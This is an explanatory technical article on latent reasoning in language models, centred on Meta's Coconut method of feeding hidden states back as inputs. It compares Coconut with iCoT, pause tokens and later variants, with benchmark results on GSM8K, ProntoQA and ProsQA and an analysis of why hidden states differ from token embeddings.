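# Latent reasoning by feeding hidden states back into a language model: Coconut, its successors and their limits

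## How a language model reads and writes its own reasoning

In latent reasoning, a language model keeps the intermediate steps of a solution as vectors (lists of numbers) instead of writing them out in words. Ordinarily, a model works through a problem by writing text called a chain of thought, and each line it writes becomes part of the input for the next. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, published in December 2024 by Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues at Meta and UC San Diego, introduced Coconut, a method that feeds the model's last internal vector directly back in as its next input. Several groups have since built variants, which differ in how they make the vector and how they train the model to use it. All of these methods alter the loop that an ordinary language model runs once for every token it produces.

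### The loop

Tokens are the units of text a model handles. They can be whole words, fragments of words or single characters (Quanta Magazine, *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language*, 2025). Each model has a fixed vocabulary V of tokens. GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019 used in much of the early work on latent reasoning, has about 50,000. For every token x, the model stores a learned vector e(x) of d numbers, called the token embedding. In the smallest GPT-2, d is 768. The embeddings form a table E with one row per token and d columns. Hao and colleagues use Eₜ for something else, the list of vectors that enter the model at step t.

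Given a text x₁, …, xₜ, the model looks up the embedding of each token, adds information about its position, and passes the vectors through a stack of L layers. A layer has two parts. Attention lets each position gather information from itself and from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. The last layer produces, at position t, the hidden state hₜ, which again has d numbers. A matrix W, the output head, turns hₜ into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

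p(xₜ₊₁ = v | x₁, …, xₜ) = exp(wᵥ · hₜ) / Σᵤ exp(wᵤ · hₜ)

Here wᵥ is the row of W for token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software running the model then picks one token, either the most probable (greedy decoding) or a random draw from the distribution. It looks up the token's embedding e(xₜ₊₁), appends it to the input and starts again. The hidden state and the token embedding have the same length d, so the arithmetic still works if hₜ replaces e(xₜ₊₁). Coconut makes this substitution.

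Suppose seven spoons cost $21 and we want the cost of five. A model trained to write its working produces 21/7=3, then 5*3=15, then the answer, 15. At the first equals sign, the hidden state gives most of the probability to the token "3". The software picks "3" and looks up its embedding, and from then on the 3 is part of the input, like the 7 and the 21. The pass that produces "15" can use it from the first layer. A model that has to answer at once must divide and then multiply in a single pass, so it has to finish the division in the lower layers to leave the upper ones free for the multiplication.

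### What a written step adds

Two operations fit easily into one pass, but twenty may not, because information in a transformer moves in only one direction. Each layer takes its input from the layer below, at the same position or an earlier one, so the number of layers limits how many operations the model can chain together when each needs the result of the last. A longer question gives the model more positions to process in parallel but almost no extra depth. The model can get around this limit by writing tokens. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes the chain of thought as the only route by which a transformer can send information from later layers back to earlier ones.

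Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a formula for how many elementary operations can follow one another within a pass. For a standard transformer reading S tokens it is roughly

L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, a width of 768 and a maximum input of 1,024 tokens, so one pass over a full input takes about 800 operations in sequence. Doubling the length of the text would add 12 operations, and adding a layer would add 67. In Hao and colleagues' experiments, GPT-2's written reasoning on school arithmetic averaged 25 tokens. Writing a chain of that length gives the model 25 passes in a row, each with the earlier results in its input.

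*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses complexity theory to show what written steps add to a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision. Without them, the transformer can solve only problems in the class AC⁰, which are those that a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a fixed number of layers however long the input grows. With T written steps, and an embedding size that grows as the logarithm of the input length, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve, in effect by writing down the value of one gate per token. In experiments on tasks thought to be inherently serial, such as composing permutations and repeated squaring, a shallow model was enough when it could write steps, but models without written steps needed many layers or failed.

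How much computational power a chain of thought adds depends on its length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that a number of steps logarithmic in the input length adds little, while a linear number adds substantial power on sequential problems. These theorems describe what a transformer could compute with some setting of its weights. They don't show whether training finds that setting, which much of the work on latent reasoning investigates.

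### What choosing a token discards

Writing a token also loses information, because it reduces the d numbers of the hidden state to one choice from a list. If the list has 50,000 entries, that choice carries at most log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6, bits. In *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compare about 15 bits per token with the 40,960 bits of a hidden state that has 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each, a ratio of about 2,700 to one.

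That ratio compares only capacity, so it is easy to read too much into it. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) work out the bounds more carefully in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*. A chain of N tokens can carry at most N · log₂|V| bits about the reasoning behind it, and real text carries much less because grammar makes much of it predictable. For vectors, they count only the bits per dimension that survive noise and limited precision. A vector can still carry far more than a token, but they point out that the surplus may be noise or spurious correlations. In the spoons problem, the token "3" holds everything the next step needs from the division, so losing the rest of the hidden state matters little.

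Writing out a token loses only part of the model's computation, because a transformer keeps intermediate vectors from every earlier position and later positions attend to them. But a vector from the fifth layer is available only to the sixth layer, so a later position can use it only after passing through its own first five layers. The final hidden state, which has been through every layer, is not available to any later position, and only the token is fed back into the first layer.

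Choosing a single token can harm the reasoning most when more than one continuation is likely. If the distribution gives 0.5 to one token and 0.4 to another, greedy decoding picks the first, and its embedding is the same as if its probability had been 0.99.

### The test problems

Most of the evidence on latent reasoning comes from five sets of questions. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems with numerical answers. GSM-Hard replaces the numbers in GSM8K questions with much larger ones, which makes the arithmetic harder without changing the method. MATH contains problems from high-school mathematics competitions. Each ProntoQA question has a list of rules about invented creatures, such as "every lorpus is floral", and a statement that the model must label true or false. ProsQA, which Hao and colleagues built for the Coconut paper, uses similar invented words but asks which of two categories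 a named individual belongs to.

GSM8K is old and easy for large models. GPT-4 scored 91% on it with written steps in a comparison from May 2024. The benchmark is still useful for seeing what a small model gains or loses when it stops writing out its steps.

ProsQA is the set with the forks. One of its questions lists 23 facts and ends by asking whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. The solution has three edges, an edge being a single link in the graph of facts:

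1. Tom is a terpus.
2. Every terpus is a brimpus.
3. Every brimpus is a lempus.

So Tom is a lempus. The other facts make the problem harder. Tom is also a dumpus, which leads nowhere. Every terpus is a fompus, a gerpus and a lorpus as well as a brimpus. The lorpus is a dead end, and the fompus leads only to the yerpus, which is also a dead end. The gerpus leads back to the brimpus, which gives a correct route that is one edge longer than necessary. No category Tom belongs to leads to the scrompus.

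When a model writing out its chain of reasoning reaches "Every terpus is a", it has to name one of four creatures before it has written anything about where each one leads. Hao and colleagues found that GPT-2, trained to write such chains, often chose wrong at this point. It would then invent a link that was not among the facts, or end at a category irrelevant to the question.

The graphs in ProsQA have 23 nodes and 36 edges on average, and the shortest route to the answer averages 3.8 edges. Hao and colleagues generated them by adding one node at a time and linking it to randomly chosen earlier ones, favoring deeper nodes to make the chains longer. Since every question offers two options, guessing scores about 50%.

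### Two earlier ways to do without written steps

Hao and colleagues used two forerunners of Coconut as baselines. The later one, from May 2024, is internalised (or implicit) chain of thought, or iCoT. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) start with a model that has learned to write its steps, then delete those steps during further training, one token at a time from the left. For 12 × 34, the written working is 48 + 360, which they write with each number's digits reversed, as 8 4 + 0 6 3. The first stage removes the 8, the second removes the 4, and after six stages the model must answer directly. Because each deletion changes the task abruptly, they reset the optimiser each time and occasionally delete a few tokens ahead of schedule. GPT-2 Small learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy, compared with zero when trained on questions and answers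 alone, and ran 11 times faster than with written steps. On GSM8K it reached 30%, compared with 13% for direct answers and 41% with written steps. The gain varied considerably between models. Mistral 7B rose from 38% to 51%, while Phi-3 3.8B rose only from 28% to 31%, far below the 74% it scored with written steps. As Sheffield and colleagues note, the method adds no depth to a pass, so it can only teach a model to make better use of its existing layers.

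The other forerunner, pause tokens, dates from October 2023 and adds computation without adding content. Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think before you speak*, gave the model one extra token with a learned embedding, placed 10 or 50 copies of it after the question, and ignored the model's output until the last copy. Each copy gives the layers another position to compute on, but the top layer's output is not fed back into the bottom layer. A one-billion-parameter model improved on eight of nine tasks when both its pretraining and its fine-tuning included pauses. Its score rose by 18 points on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, and from 7.5% to 8.5% on GSM8K. Pauses introduced only at fine-tuning helped less often and lowered the GSM8K score. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, proved that at fixed precision,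 enough pauses let a transformer compute everything in the class AC⁰, but no further. Li and colleagues showed that written steps can take a transformer beyond that class.

*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that transformers can learn to internalise written steps for parity, the problem of telling whether a list contains an odd or even number of ones. It uses a version of iCoT that fills the deleted positions with zeros, so the sequence stays at full length. *Masked Self-Distillation* (2026) replaces gradual deletion with a frozen teacher model that receives the question and the first part of the reasoning. The student is given only the question and learns to match the teacher's predictions for what comes after that first part.

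As baselines, iCoT trains on written steps but adds no computation when it answers, while pause tokens add extra positions but, in Hao and colleagues' set-up, involve no training on written steps. On GSM8K with GPT-2, pause tokens scored 16.4%, no better than the 16.5% for answering directly. This was a weak form of the method, because GPT-2's pretraining included no pauses. The ProsQA result for iCoT is harder to reconcile with the view that the reasoning comes from latent vectors. iCoT scored 98.2% without writing out steps or passing vectors back, compared with 77.5% for written chains and 76.7% for direct answers.

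## Coconut: the hidden state as the next input

A model trained with Coconut works in two modes. In language mode, it generates a token at each step and takes that token's embedding as its next input, as an ordinary language model does. In latent mode, it generates no token and takes its last hidden state as the next input instead. Hao and colleagues call a hidden state used this way a continuous thought.

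### The input sequence

Two special tokens mark where the latent stretch begins and ends. Let the begin marker stand at position i, directly after the question, and the end marker at position j. At any position t between the two, the model's input vectors are

Eₜ = [e(x₁), …, e(xᵢ), hᵢ, hᵢ₊₁, …, hₜ₋₁]  for i < t < j

The first thought is hᵢ, the hidden state at the begin marker, which the model computes after reading the whole question. It becomes the input at position i + 1. The hidden state at position i + 1 is the second thought and becomes the input at position i + 2, and so on. From the end marker onwards, the inputs are token embeddings again:

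Eₜ = [e(x₁), …, e(xᵢ), hᵢ, …, hⱼ₋₂, e(xⱼ), …, e(xₜ)]  for t ≥ j

(The paper prints hⱼ₋₁ as the last thought here, which would make the list one vector too long.) With n thoughts, j equals i + n + 1. The model still adds position information to every input, including thoughts, and later positions can attend to a thought as they would to a word. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026), which retrained Coconut on ProsQA, describes the implementation. The sequence contains a placeholder token at each latent position, and the software replaces its embedding with the hidden state from the previous pass.

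No change of size or direction takes place between the top of the model and the bottom. But the hidden state has already been through GPT-2's final normalisation layer, the last operation before the output head. Each of GPT-2's layers adds its result to the vector it received, so the running sum r can grow large on its way up the stack. The normalisation layer subtracts the mean μ of the d numbers in r, divides by their standard deviation σ, and applies a learned gain g and offset b to each number:

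h = g ⊙ (r − μ) / σ + b

Before the gain and offset, the result always has length √d, or about 27.7 when d is 768. This keeps a thought's size bounded however many times the loop runs, whereas the raw sum could grow with every pass. Normalising doesn't make the thought resemble a token embedding, because GPT-2 learned the gain and offset in pretraining, when the normalised vector went to the output head and never back to the first layer.

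In latent mode, the model doesn't use next-token probabilities. Researchers can still multiply a thought by the output head W to see which tokens score highest.

The software also needs a rule for ending the latent stretch. Hao and colleagues tried a small classifier that predicts from each thought whether to stop, and they tried a constant number of thoughts for every question. The two methods worked about equally well, so Hao and colleagues used a constant number, which was six for all three sets of questions in their main GPT-2 comparison.

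### The training curriculum

A set of solved problems contains questions, written steps and answers, but no correct values for the thoughts, so training cannot compare a thought with a target. Coconut gets around this by borrowing the idea behind iCoT, the method that deletes written steps gradually. Training starts from a model that writes all its steps. At stage k, the first k written steps give way to k × c continuous thoughts, where c is the number of thoughts per step. For GSM8K, Hao and colleagues set c to 2. The spoons problem, with its two written steps, then goes through these stages:

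| Stage | What follows the question | Passes in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21/7=3, then 5*3=15, then the answer 15 | 1 |
| 1 | two thoughts, then 5*3=15, then the answer 15 | 3 |
| 2 | four thoughts, then the answer 15 | 5 |
| 3 | six thoughts, then the answer 15 | 7 |
| Final | six thoughts, then the answer 15 | 7 |

By stage 3, the problem has no steps left to delete. The official code, Facebook Research's *Coconut*, has a setting that adds thoughts to such short problems anyway, so that every question has the same number. The final stage is for longer problems. It keeps the six thoughts and deletes any remaining written steps, so a five-step problem loses its last two steps at once.

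Stage 0 lasts six epochs (passes through the training data) and each later stage lasts three. The model then stays in the final stage until epoch 50, so it trains with no written steps for 35 of the 50 epochs. The GSM8K training set is an enlarged, synthetic version with 385,620 problems, and its steps are bare equations like those in the spoons example.

ProntoQA has 9,000 training questions and ProsQA has 17,886. For both, c is 1, and since no chain has more than six steps, the initial stage is followed by six more, each lasting five epochs. In the ProsQA question about Tom, stage 1 replaces "Tom is a terpus" with one thought, and at stage 3 only the sentence "Tom is a lempus" remains.

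At every stage, the loss counts only the text after the thoughts. If x is the question, s₁ to s_M are the written steps, y is the answer and z₁, z₂ and so on are the thoughts, the loss at stage k is

Lₖ = −log p(sₖ₊₁, …, s_M, y | x, z₁, …, z_kc)

The deleted steps s₁ to sₖ do not appear in the loss, so training never checks whether a thought matches the step it replaced or whether the step could be recovered from it. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a condensed version of this loss and describes it as teaching the model to compress the deleted steps. Hao and colleagues explicitly reject that description. In their view, the loss rewards whatever helps predict the remaining text, so the model is free to find a better representation than the written one.

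The spoons problem shows how much freedom this leaves. At stage 1 the remaining text is 5*3=15, so the model must have the 3 ready once it has written the multiplication sign. At stage 2 only the answer remains. The loss would be just as low if the thoughts held 105, from multiplying 21 by 5 before dividing by 7, or if they held nothing useful and the model worked out 15 from the question by a shortcut that doesn't depend on them.

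In at least one case, the first thought resembled a first step. The problem's solution was 3 × 3 × 60, and when Hao and colleagues applied the output head to the first thought, the resulting tokens included "180" and "9", which are the results of starting with 3 × 60 and 3 × 3 respectively.

Like iCoT, Coconut resets the optimiser at each change of stage. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, computes each weight's update from running averages of past gradients and their squares, and without a reset those averages would carry over from the previous stage. When Deng and colleagues trained iCoT to multiply seven-digit numbers, it did worse without the reset. It also did worse when they deleted 16 tokens per epoch instead of eight, or deleted from the end of the working instead of the beginning. Coconut also deletes from the beginning, but it removes a whole step at a time.

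Under this schedule, a model in a late stage forgets the earlier ones. For their analysis, Hao and colleagues trained a variant in which each training example comes from another stage with probability 0.3. This single model can produce any number of thoughts from zero to six and then write out the remaining steps in words.

### Why training is slow

Training on written steps is fast because the data already contain the whole text, so the model can process the question, steps and answer in a single pass and compute the loss at all positions at once. Continuous thoughts cannot be processed in a single pass because they are not in the data, and the model must compute each one before it can compute the next.

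At stage 2, the spoons problem has four thoughts and needs five passes. The first pass processes the question and the begin marker and produces the first thought. The second pass takes that thought as input and produces the second, and two more passes produce the third and fourth. The fifth pass takes the fourth thought, the end marker and the answer as input and yields the loss. In general, n thoughts need n + 1 passes. The software can store attention results from earlier positions to avoid recomputing them, but no pass can start until the previous one has finished.

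The gradient then flows back through all n + 1 passes, because each hidden state is a differentiable function of the weights. Choosing a token at each step would block the gradient, since that choice is discrete. Training can therefore use an error in the answer to adjust how the model computes its first thought.

Wu, Teng and Tu (2025), in *Parallel Continuous Chain-of-Thought with Jacobi Iteration*, trained GPT-2 on the enlarged GSM8K data using two H800 GPUs. Training took 24.9 hours with 12 continuous thoughts, 11.9 hours with 24 pause tokens, and 4.4 hours with ordinary written steps. They used CODI's training method, in which one model learns written and latent reasoning side by side, instead of Coconut's curriculum. This accounts for much of the extra time over written steps. Pause tokens are a fairer comparison because they had the same training but no feedback, and the sequential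 passes took roughly twice as long as they did.

Their remedy is to compute all the thoughts at once and then correct them. The first pass fills every latent position with a dummy token. In each later round, every latent position takes as input the hidden state that the preceding position produced in the previous round. With no later rounds, the method amounts to pause tokens, and with as many as there are thoughts, it gives exactly the sequential result. With a number in between, the early thoughts match the sequential result but the later ones only approximate it. *MIRAGE* (2026), which trains agents to operate mobile phones, uses a similar scheme and shows that the first K thoughts are exact after K rounds.

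Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 with 24 thoughts and three further rounds in 13.7 hours. It scored 49.5% on GSM8K, compared with 48.2% for the sequential version. More rounds brought the computation closer to the exact chain, but they usually lowered accuracy and made training unstable. The thoughts also did not converge from one round to the next, and Wu and colleagues do not explain why.

Stopping early can hurt performance if the model later runs the exact loop. *The Temporal Residual* (2026) feeds the last layer's output back at every token of ordinary text, and trains with six parallel passes, computing gradients only for the last two. Models trained with fewer passes did well when run with the same number, but got worse as additional passes approached the exact recurrence that a model runs when it generates text.

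### Results on GPT-2

Hao and colleagues compared Coconut with four baselines and three reduced versions of itself. All start from the same pretrained GPT-2. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the average number of tokens the model generated per question in brackets.

| Method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9 (25.0) | 98.8 (92.5) | 77.5 (49.4) |
| Direct answer | 16.5 (2.2) | 93.8 (3.0) | 76.7 (8.2) |
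| iCoT | 30.0 (2.2) | 99.8 (3.0) | 98.2 (8.2) |
| Pause tokens, no written steps in training | 16.4 (2.2) | 77.7 (3.0) | 75.9 (8.2) |
| Coconut | 34.1 (8.2) | 99.8 (9.0) | 97.0 (14.2) |
| Coconut without the curriculum | 14.4 (8.2) | 52.4 (9.0) | 76.1 (14.2) |
| Curriculum without thoughts | 21.6 (2.3) | 99.9 (3.0) | 95.5 (8.2) |
| Curriculum with pause tokens | 24.1 (2.2) | 100.0 (3.0) | 96.6 (8.2) |

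Coconut's token counts include its six thoughts. Pause tokens are not counted, because the model doesn't generate them and can process them together with the question.

On GSM8K, Coconut was twice as accurate as direct answering and used a third as many tokens as written reasoning, but its accuracy was 8.8 points below that of written reasoning. The written steps in this comparison were already terse. On an A100 GPU, handling one question at a time, Coconut took 0.09 seconds per problem, compared with 0.26 for written steps and 0.03 for a direct answer. The time saving was largest on ProntoQA, where the written chains are long and Coconut took 0.11 seconds instead of 0.85.

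ProntoQA is a weak test of reasoning ability here, because GPT-2 answers 93.8% of the questions correctly with no intermediate steps. On ProsQA, latent reasoning appears to win by almost 20 points. Hao and colleagues attribute this to a form of breadth-first search, in which one thought holds several candidate steps at once and later thoughts eliminate the bad ones. But two of the reduced versions come within 1.5 points of Coconut on ProsQA without feeding back any hidden states.

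### Curriculum and feedback

The version without the curriculum trains from the start on questions, six thoughts and answers. It has the same architecture and number of sequential passes as full Coconut. On GSM8K it scored 14.4%, slightly below direct answering, and on ProsQA it matched direct answering. On ProntoQA, where the answer is true or false, it scored 52.4%, close to guessing, while the same GPT-2 without thoughts scored 93.8%. So adding thoughts that the model never learned to use can make it fail a task it could otherwise do.

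The same thing happened when *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) trained models on a graph-search task. Models trained with continuous thoughts at full length and full difficulty from the beginning scored 47.8%, while those trained without any thoughts on a schedule of rising difficulty scored 49.0%. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* offers a theorem that a curriculum is necessary.

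The other two reduced versions keep the curriculum but remove the feedback. One deletes the written steps stage by stage without replacing them. The other replaces them with learned pause tokens, one for each of Coconut's thoughts, so it differs from Coconut only in not passing the hidden state back.

On GSM8K, the curriculum alone raises the score from 16.5% to 21.6%. Adding pause tokens raises it to 24.1%, and feeding back the hidden state raises it to 34.1%. The feedback thus accounts for 10 of the 17.6 points that Coconut gains over direct answering. On ProsQA, the curriculum alone raises the score from 76.7% to 95.5%, pause tokens add 1.1 points, and feedback adds 0.4 points, or two of the 500 test questions.

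*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) trained both versions again and found much the same pattern. On GSM8K, GPT-2 scored 35.7% with Coconut and 26.4% with pause tokens under Coconut's curriculum. On ProsQA, the scores were 98.0% and 95.4%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

The two tasks differ in how much each step depends on the previous one. In a word problem, the second calculation usually needs the result of the first, and pause tokens give the model no way to send a finished result back to its first layer. GPT-2's 12 layers are evidently enough to solve ProsQA in a single pass after training, even though that task also looks sequential. Hao and colleagues concede that computing capacity may not be the bottleneck on their two logic tasks.

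On ProsQA, GPT-2 seems to lack training that makes it look ahead. A model that learns from complete written chains practises predicting the next step, and the first of those steps depends on facts several links away. Later stages of the curriculum remove the first steps, so the model has to get further along the chain before it writes anything. An experiment by Hao and colleagues supports this explanation. They made the variant trained on a mixture of stages write out every step, with no thoughts. It still answered more ProsQA questions correctly and invented fewer links than the model trained only on written chains. The 77.5% for written reasoning therefore partly reflects how that model learned to write its steps, and it understates what written steps can achieve on ProsQA.

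Coconut's lead on GSM8K also depends on which method it is compared with. Feedback adds 10 points when the curriculum is coarse, but Coconut is only 4.1 points ahead of iCoT, the best method without feedback. Hao and colleagues call the gap between iCoT and their curriculum without thoughts small, but on GSM8K it is 8.4 points (30.0% against 21.6%), even though neither method uses latent steps. They suggest that iCoT gains from deleting one token at a time and from a few other refinements. If so, Coconut might gain from them too, but nobody in the comparison trained it that way. The iCoT figure comes from the earlier paper by Deng and colleagues, not from a new run.

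The training method can also change the size of the effect. Under CODI's training, Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 scored 48.2% with continuous thoughts and 39.3% with pause tokens, a 9-point gap close to the one under Coconut's curriculum. Llama 3.2 1B, a newer and larger model, scored 50.5% with continuous thoughts, 51.8% with pause tokens, and 52.4% with neither. For Llama, feedback doubled the work of training without improving the score.

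### More thoughts and larger models

Accuracy on GSM8K rose steadily as Hao and colleagues increased the number of thoughts per step from zero to two, but with three it dropped slightly and varied more between runs. Their training logs show a sharp spike in the loss when three new thoughts are added at once, especially at the start of the final stage, and they propose adding thoughts one at a time. Adding them all at once may not be the only problem, however. When *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reran Coconut with between 6 and 21 thoughts, accuracy stayed between 31% and 34%, while the speed advantage shrank from 3.1 times to 1.4 times.

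Larger models gained less from Coconut than GPT-2 did. With one thought per step, Coconut raised GSM8K accuracy over direct answers from 26.0% to 31.7% for Llama 3.2 3B and from 42.2% to 43.6% for Llama 3 8B. Hao and colleagues give no scores for written steps on these two models. They suspect the gains were smaller because long pretraining on text makes it harder for a model to switch to vectors. The small gains may also partly reflect much shorter training, with three epochs of written steps and one epoch for each later stage.

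Aswal and colleagues report results for a larger model, Llama 3.2 1B. On GSM8K, it scored 53.3% with written reasoning steps and 33.2% with Coconut, a gap of about 20 points, compared with 8.8 for the original GPT-2. With pause tokens under the same curriculum it scored 26.8%, so feeding hidden states back still helped by about 6 points. On ProsQA, where GPT-2 had struggled with written chains, Llama scored 96.8% with them, and Coconut's lead shrank to less than 3 points.

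They also trained the variant that mixes in other stages. Mixing lowered GPT-2's GSM8K score from 35.7% to 30.8% but raised Llama's from 33.2% to 51.7%, almost level with written steps. The Llama variant still scored 49.4% when they removed the thoughts at test time, so most of the improvement can't come from better thoughts. A likely reason for the improvement is that a model that keeps training on the early stages doesn't forget how to write out its steps.

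## Why a hidden state is not an embedding, and SoftCoT's learned projection

Coconut can feed a hidden state back as an input because hidden states and token embeddings both contain d numbers. Equal size doesn't make them interchangeable, and several later methods start from the claim that Coconut's weak results on larger models come from treating them as if they were. Deng, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, make the case in three steps:

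1. Hidden states and token embeddings follow different distributions.
2. During pretraining, the early layers received only token embeddings, so their weights suit that distribution.
3. Raw hidden states therefore disturb the early layers, which makes training unstable and lowers accuracy.

They offer this as a possible explanation for Coconut's limits, and their evidence concerns mainly the difference in distribution.

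### Measuring the difference

Deng, Pang and colleagues ran Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on GSM8K and compared its last-layer hidden states with its token embeddings. They first plotted both using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The hidden states and the embeddings formed clearly separate clouds. They found a similar separation in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics.

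They also computed two distances between the distributions. The Fréchet distance summarises each collection by its mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how the vectors spread around the mean:

F = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The first term is the squared distance between the centres. The second, in which Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix, compares the size and orientation of the spreads. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) uses a similarity function k, typically one that is close to 1 for neighbouring vectors and close to 0 for distant ones:

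MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are random hidden states, y and y′ are random embeddings, and E denotes an average. If both collections came from the same distribution, a hidden state would on average be as similar to an embedding as to another hidden state, and MMD² would be zero. With a suitable k, MMD² can also detect differences in shape between distributions with the same mean and covariance, which the Fréchet distance misses.

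Both distances were large, but a difference in vector length alone could explain this. If the hidden states were the embeddings stretched by a factor s, the Fréchet distance would be (s − 1)² times the average squared length of an embedding, even though every vector kept its direction. Length also affects the plots and MMD².

Cosine similarity ignores length, and Deng, Pang and colleagues estimated it from randomly sampled pairs. A low value would be hard to interpret without a baseline, because two random directions in 2,048 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. Comparing each hidden state with the embedding of the token it predicts would be more informative.

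### How long the vectors are

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports average lengths for latent vectors in GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. *Do Recommenders Need to Think in Words?* (2026) gives the length of last-layer hidden states in Qwen3-1.7B, and *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025) gives it for two larger models.

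| Model | d | √d | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 27.7 | 24.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 45.3 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2,048 | 45.3 | about 45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 64.0 | about 140 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3,584 | 59.9 | 300 to 330 |

In the three small models, the vectors' lengths are close to √d, the length that the final normalisation produces before applying its learned gain. In the two larger models, the gain evidently makes the vectors much longer than √d, so the length that normalisation gives a thought varies from model to model.

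Token embeddings are much shorter. *Traveling Words* (Molina, 2023) measured an average length of 3.96 in the smallest GPT-2, so a latent vector there is about six times as long as a typical embedding. The average understates the gap in ordinary text, because common words such as "for", "in" and "at" have the shortest embeddings and rare tokens have the longest. In Qwen3-1.7B, which is closer in size to Llama-3.2-1B, embeddings are about 3 long and hidden states are roughly 14 times as long. *Fill the GAP* (2026), which studies models that reason about images, reports a ratio of about 290 at text positions and 4.7 at image positions.

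The gap grows as a vector passes through the layers. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) reports that the average vector length in both GPT-2 and Llama rises gradually from layer to layer, jumps in the last one, and falls at the final normalisation.

### What excess length does to the early layers

Each layer also normalises its input, which removes much of the difference. In the models discussed here, a layer's attention part takes the running vector r, normalises it, computes an update from the result, and adds the update to r:

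r′ = r + Attention(Normalise(r))

The feed-forward part does the same. Normalising a vector gives almost exactly the same result if the vector is six times as long, so the layer computes the update from an input of the usual size. The excess length matters when the layer adds the update to r. If the update has length 4 and is perpendicular to r, it turns an embedding of length 4 by 45 degrees, but a thought of length 24.4 by only 9 degrees. The early layers therefore turn a long input less than a short one.

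GPT-2 also adds a position vector to each input vector before the first layer, so if the input vector has six times its usual norm, the position vector makes up a much smaller part of the sum. Llama doesn't have this problem because it handles position inside the attention computation.

*Fill the GAP* tests the effect of length directly. It takes Monet-7B, a vision-language model already trained to reuse its hidden states as inputs, and rescales each latent vector to the typical length of an image embedding, without changing the vector's direction. This improves the model's results without retraining. Monet-7B had already been trained on the overlong vectors, so the improvement means that training had not fully compensated for their length. The test doesn't show how much improvement would remain if a model were trained with rescaled vectors from the start, or whether the result holds for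 text.

### Direction and shared matrices

*Do Recommenders Need to Think in Words?* points out that rescaling can't correct a vector that points the wrong way. But there is reason to expect GPT-2's hidden states to point in a useful direction, because the model uses the same matrix for its embedding table E and its output head W (weight tying). The score for token v is then e(v) · hₜ, so a hidden state that strongly predicts a token must have a higher dot product with that token's embedding than with the others. At the first equals sign in the spoons problem, the hidden state leans towards the embedding of "3", which is the vector the model would receive next if it wrote that token.

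Molina traced this movement in GPT-2 with the sentence "To kill two birds with one stone". In a three-dimensional projection, the vector at the position of "one" starts near the embedding of "one" and moves, layer by layer, towards the embedding of "stone".

A hidden state can give a token a high score without resembling that token's embedding. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the hidden state can contain a large component that raises every score equally and doesn't affect the prediction. It also contains the constant offset b from the final normalisation, which in GPT-2 makes common tokens such as "the" and the comma more likely. Coconut feeds these components back into the first layer with the rest of the vector.

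Weight tying doesn't remove the difference in distribution either. Deng, Pang and colleagues found separate clouds in Llama-3.2-1B, which ties its matrices. Tying also doesn't correct the hidden state's scale, as a correction used in LatentMAS, a method for passing latent vectors between agents, shows. According to *SkillMem* (2026), LatentMAS multiplies the hidden state by a matrix close to W⁺E, where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that isn't square. W⁺E maps each token's output vector as closely as possible to its input embedding. If W and E are the same matrix and its columns are linearly independent, W⁺E is the identity and leaves the hidden state unchanged, so in GPT-2 the thought would still be six times too long.

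*Latent Thoughts Tuning* (Liu, Min and Cheng, 2026) compares methods on Llama models with and without tied matrices. Its own method, LT-Tuning, uses αh + (1 − α)e as the input, where h is a hidden state and e is a mixture of token embeddings weighted by the model's next-token probabilities. For any α below 1, this input is closer than h to the region that mixtures of embeddings can occupy. Soft Thinking uses only the mixture. The table shows average accuracy in percent on four sets of arithmetic word problems. Every method started from a checkpoint already trained on written steps.

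| Model | Matrices | Written steps | Coconut | Soft Thinking | LT-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | tied | 29.9 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 36.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | tied | 50.5 | 50.3 | 44.5 | 52.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | separate | 61.7 | 41.5 | 66.0 | 68.8 |

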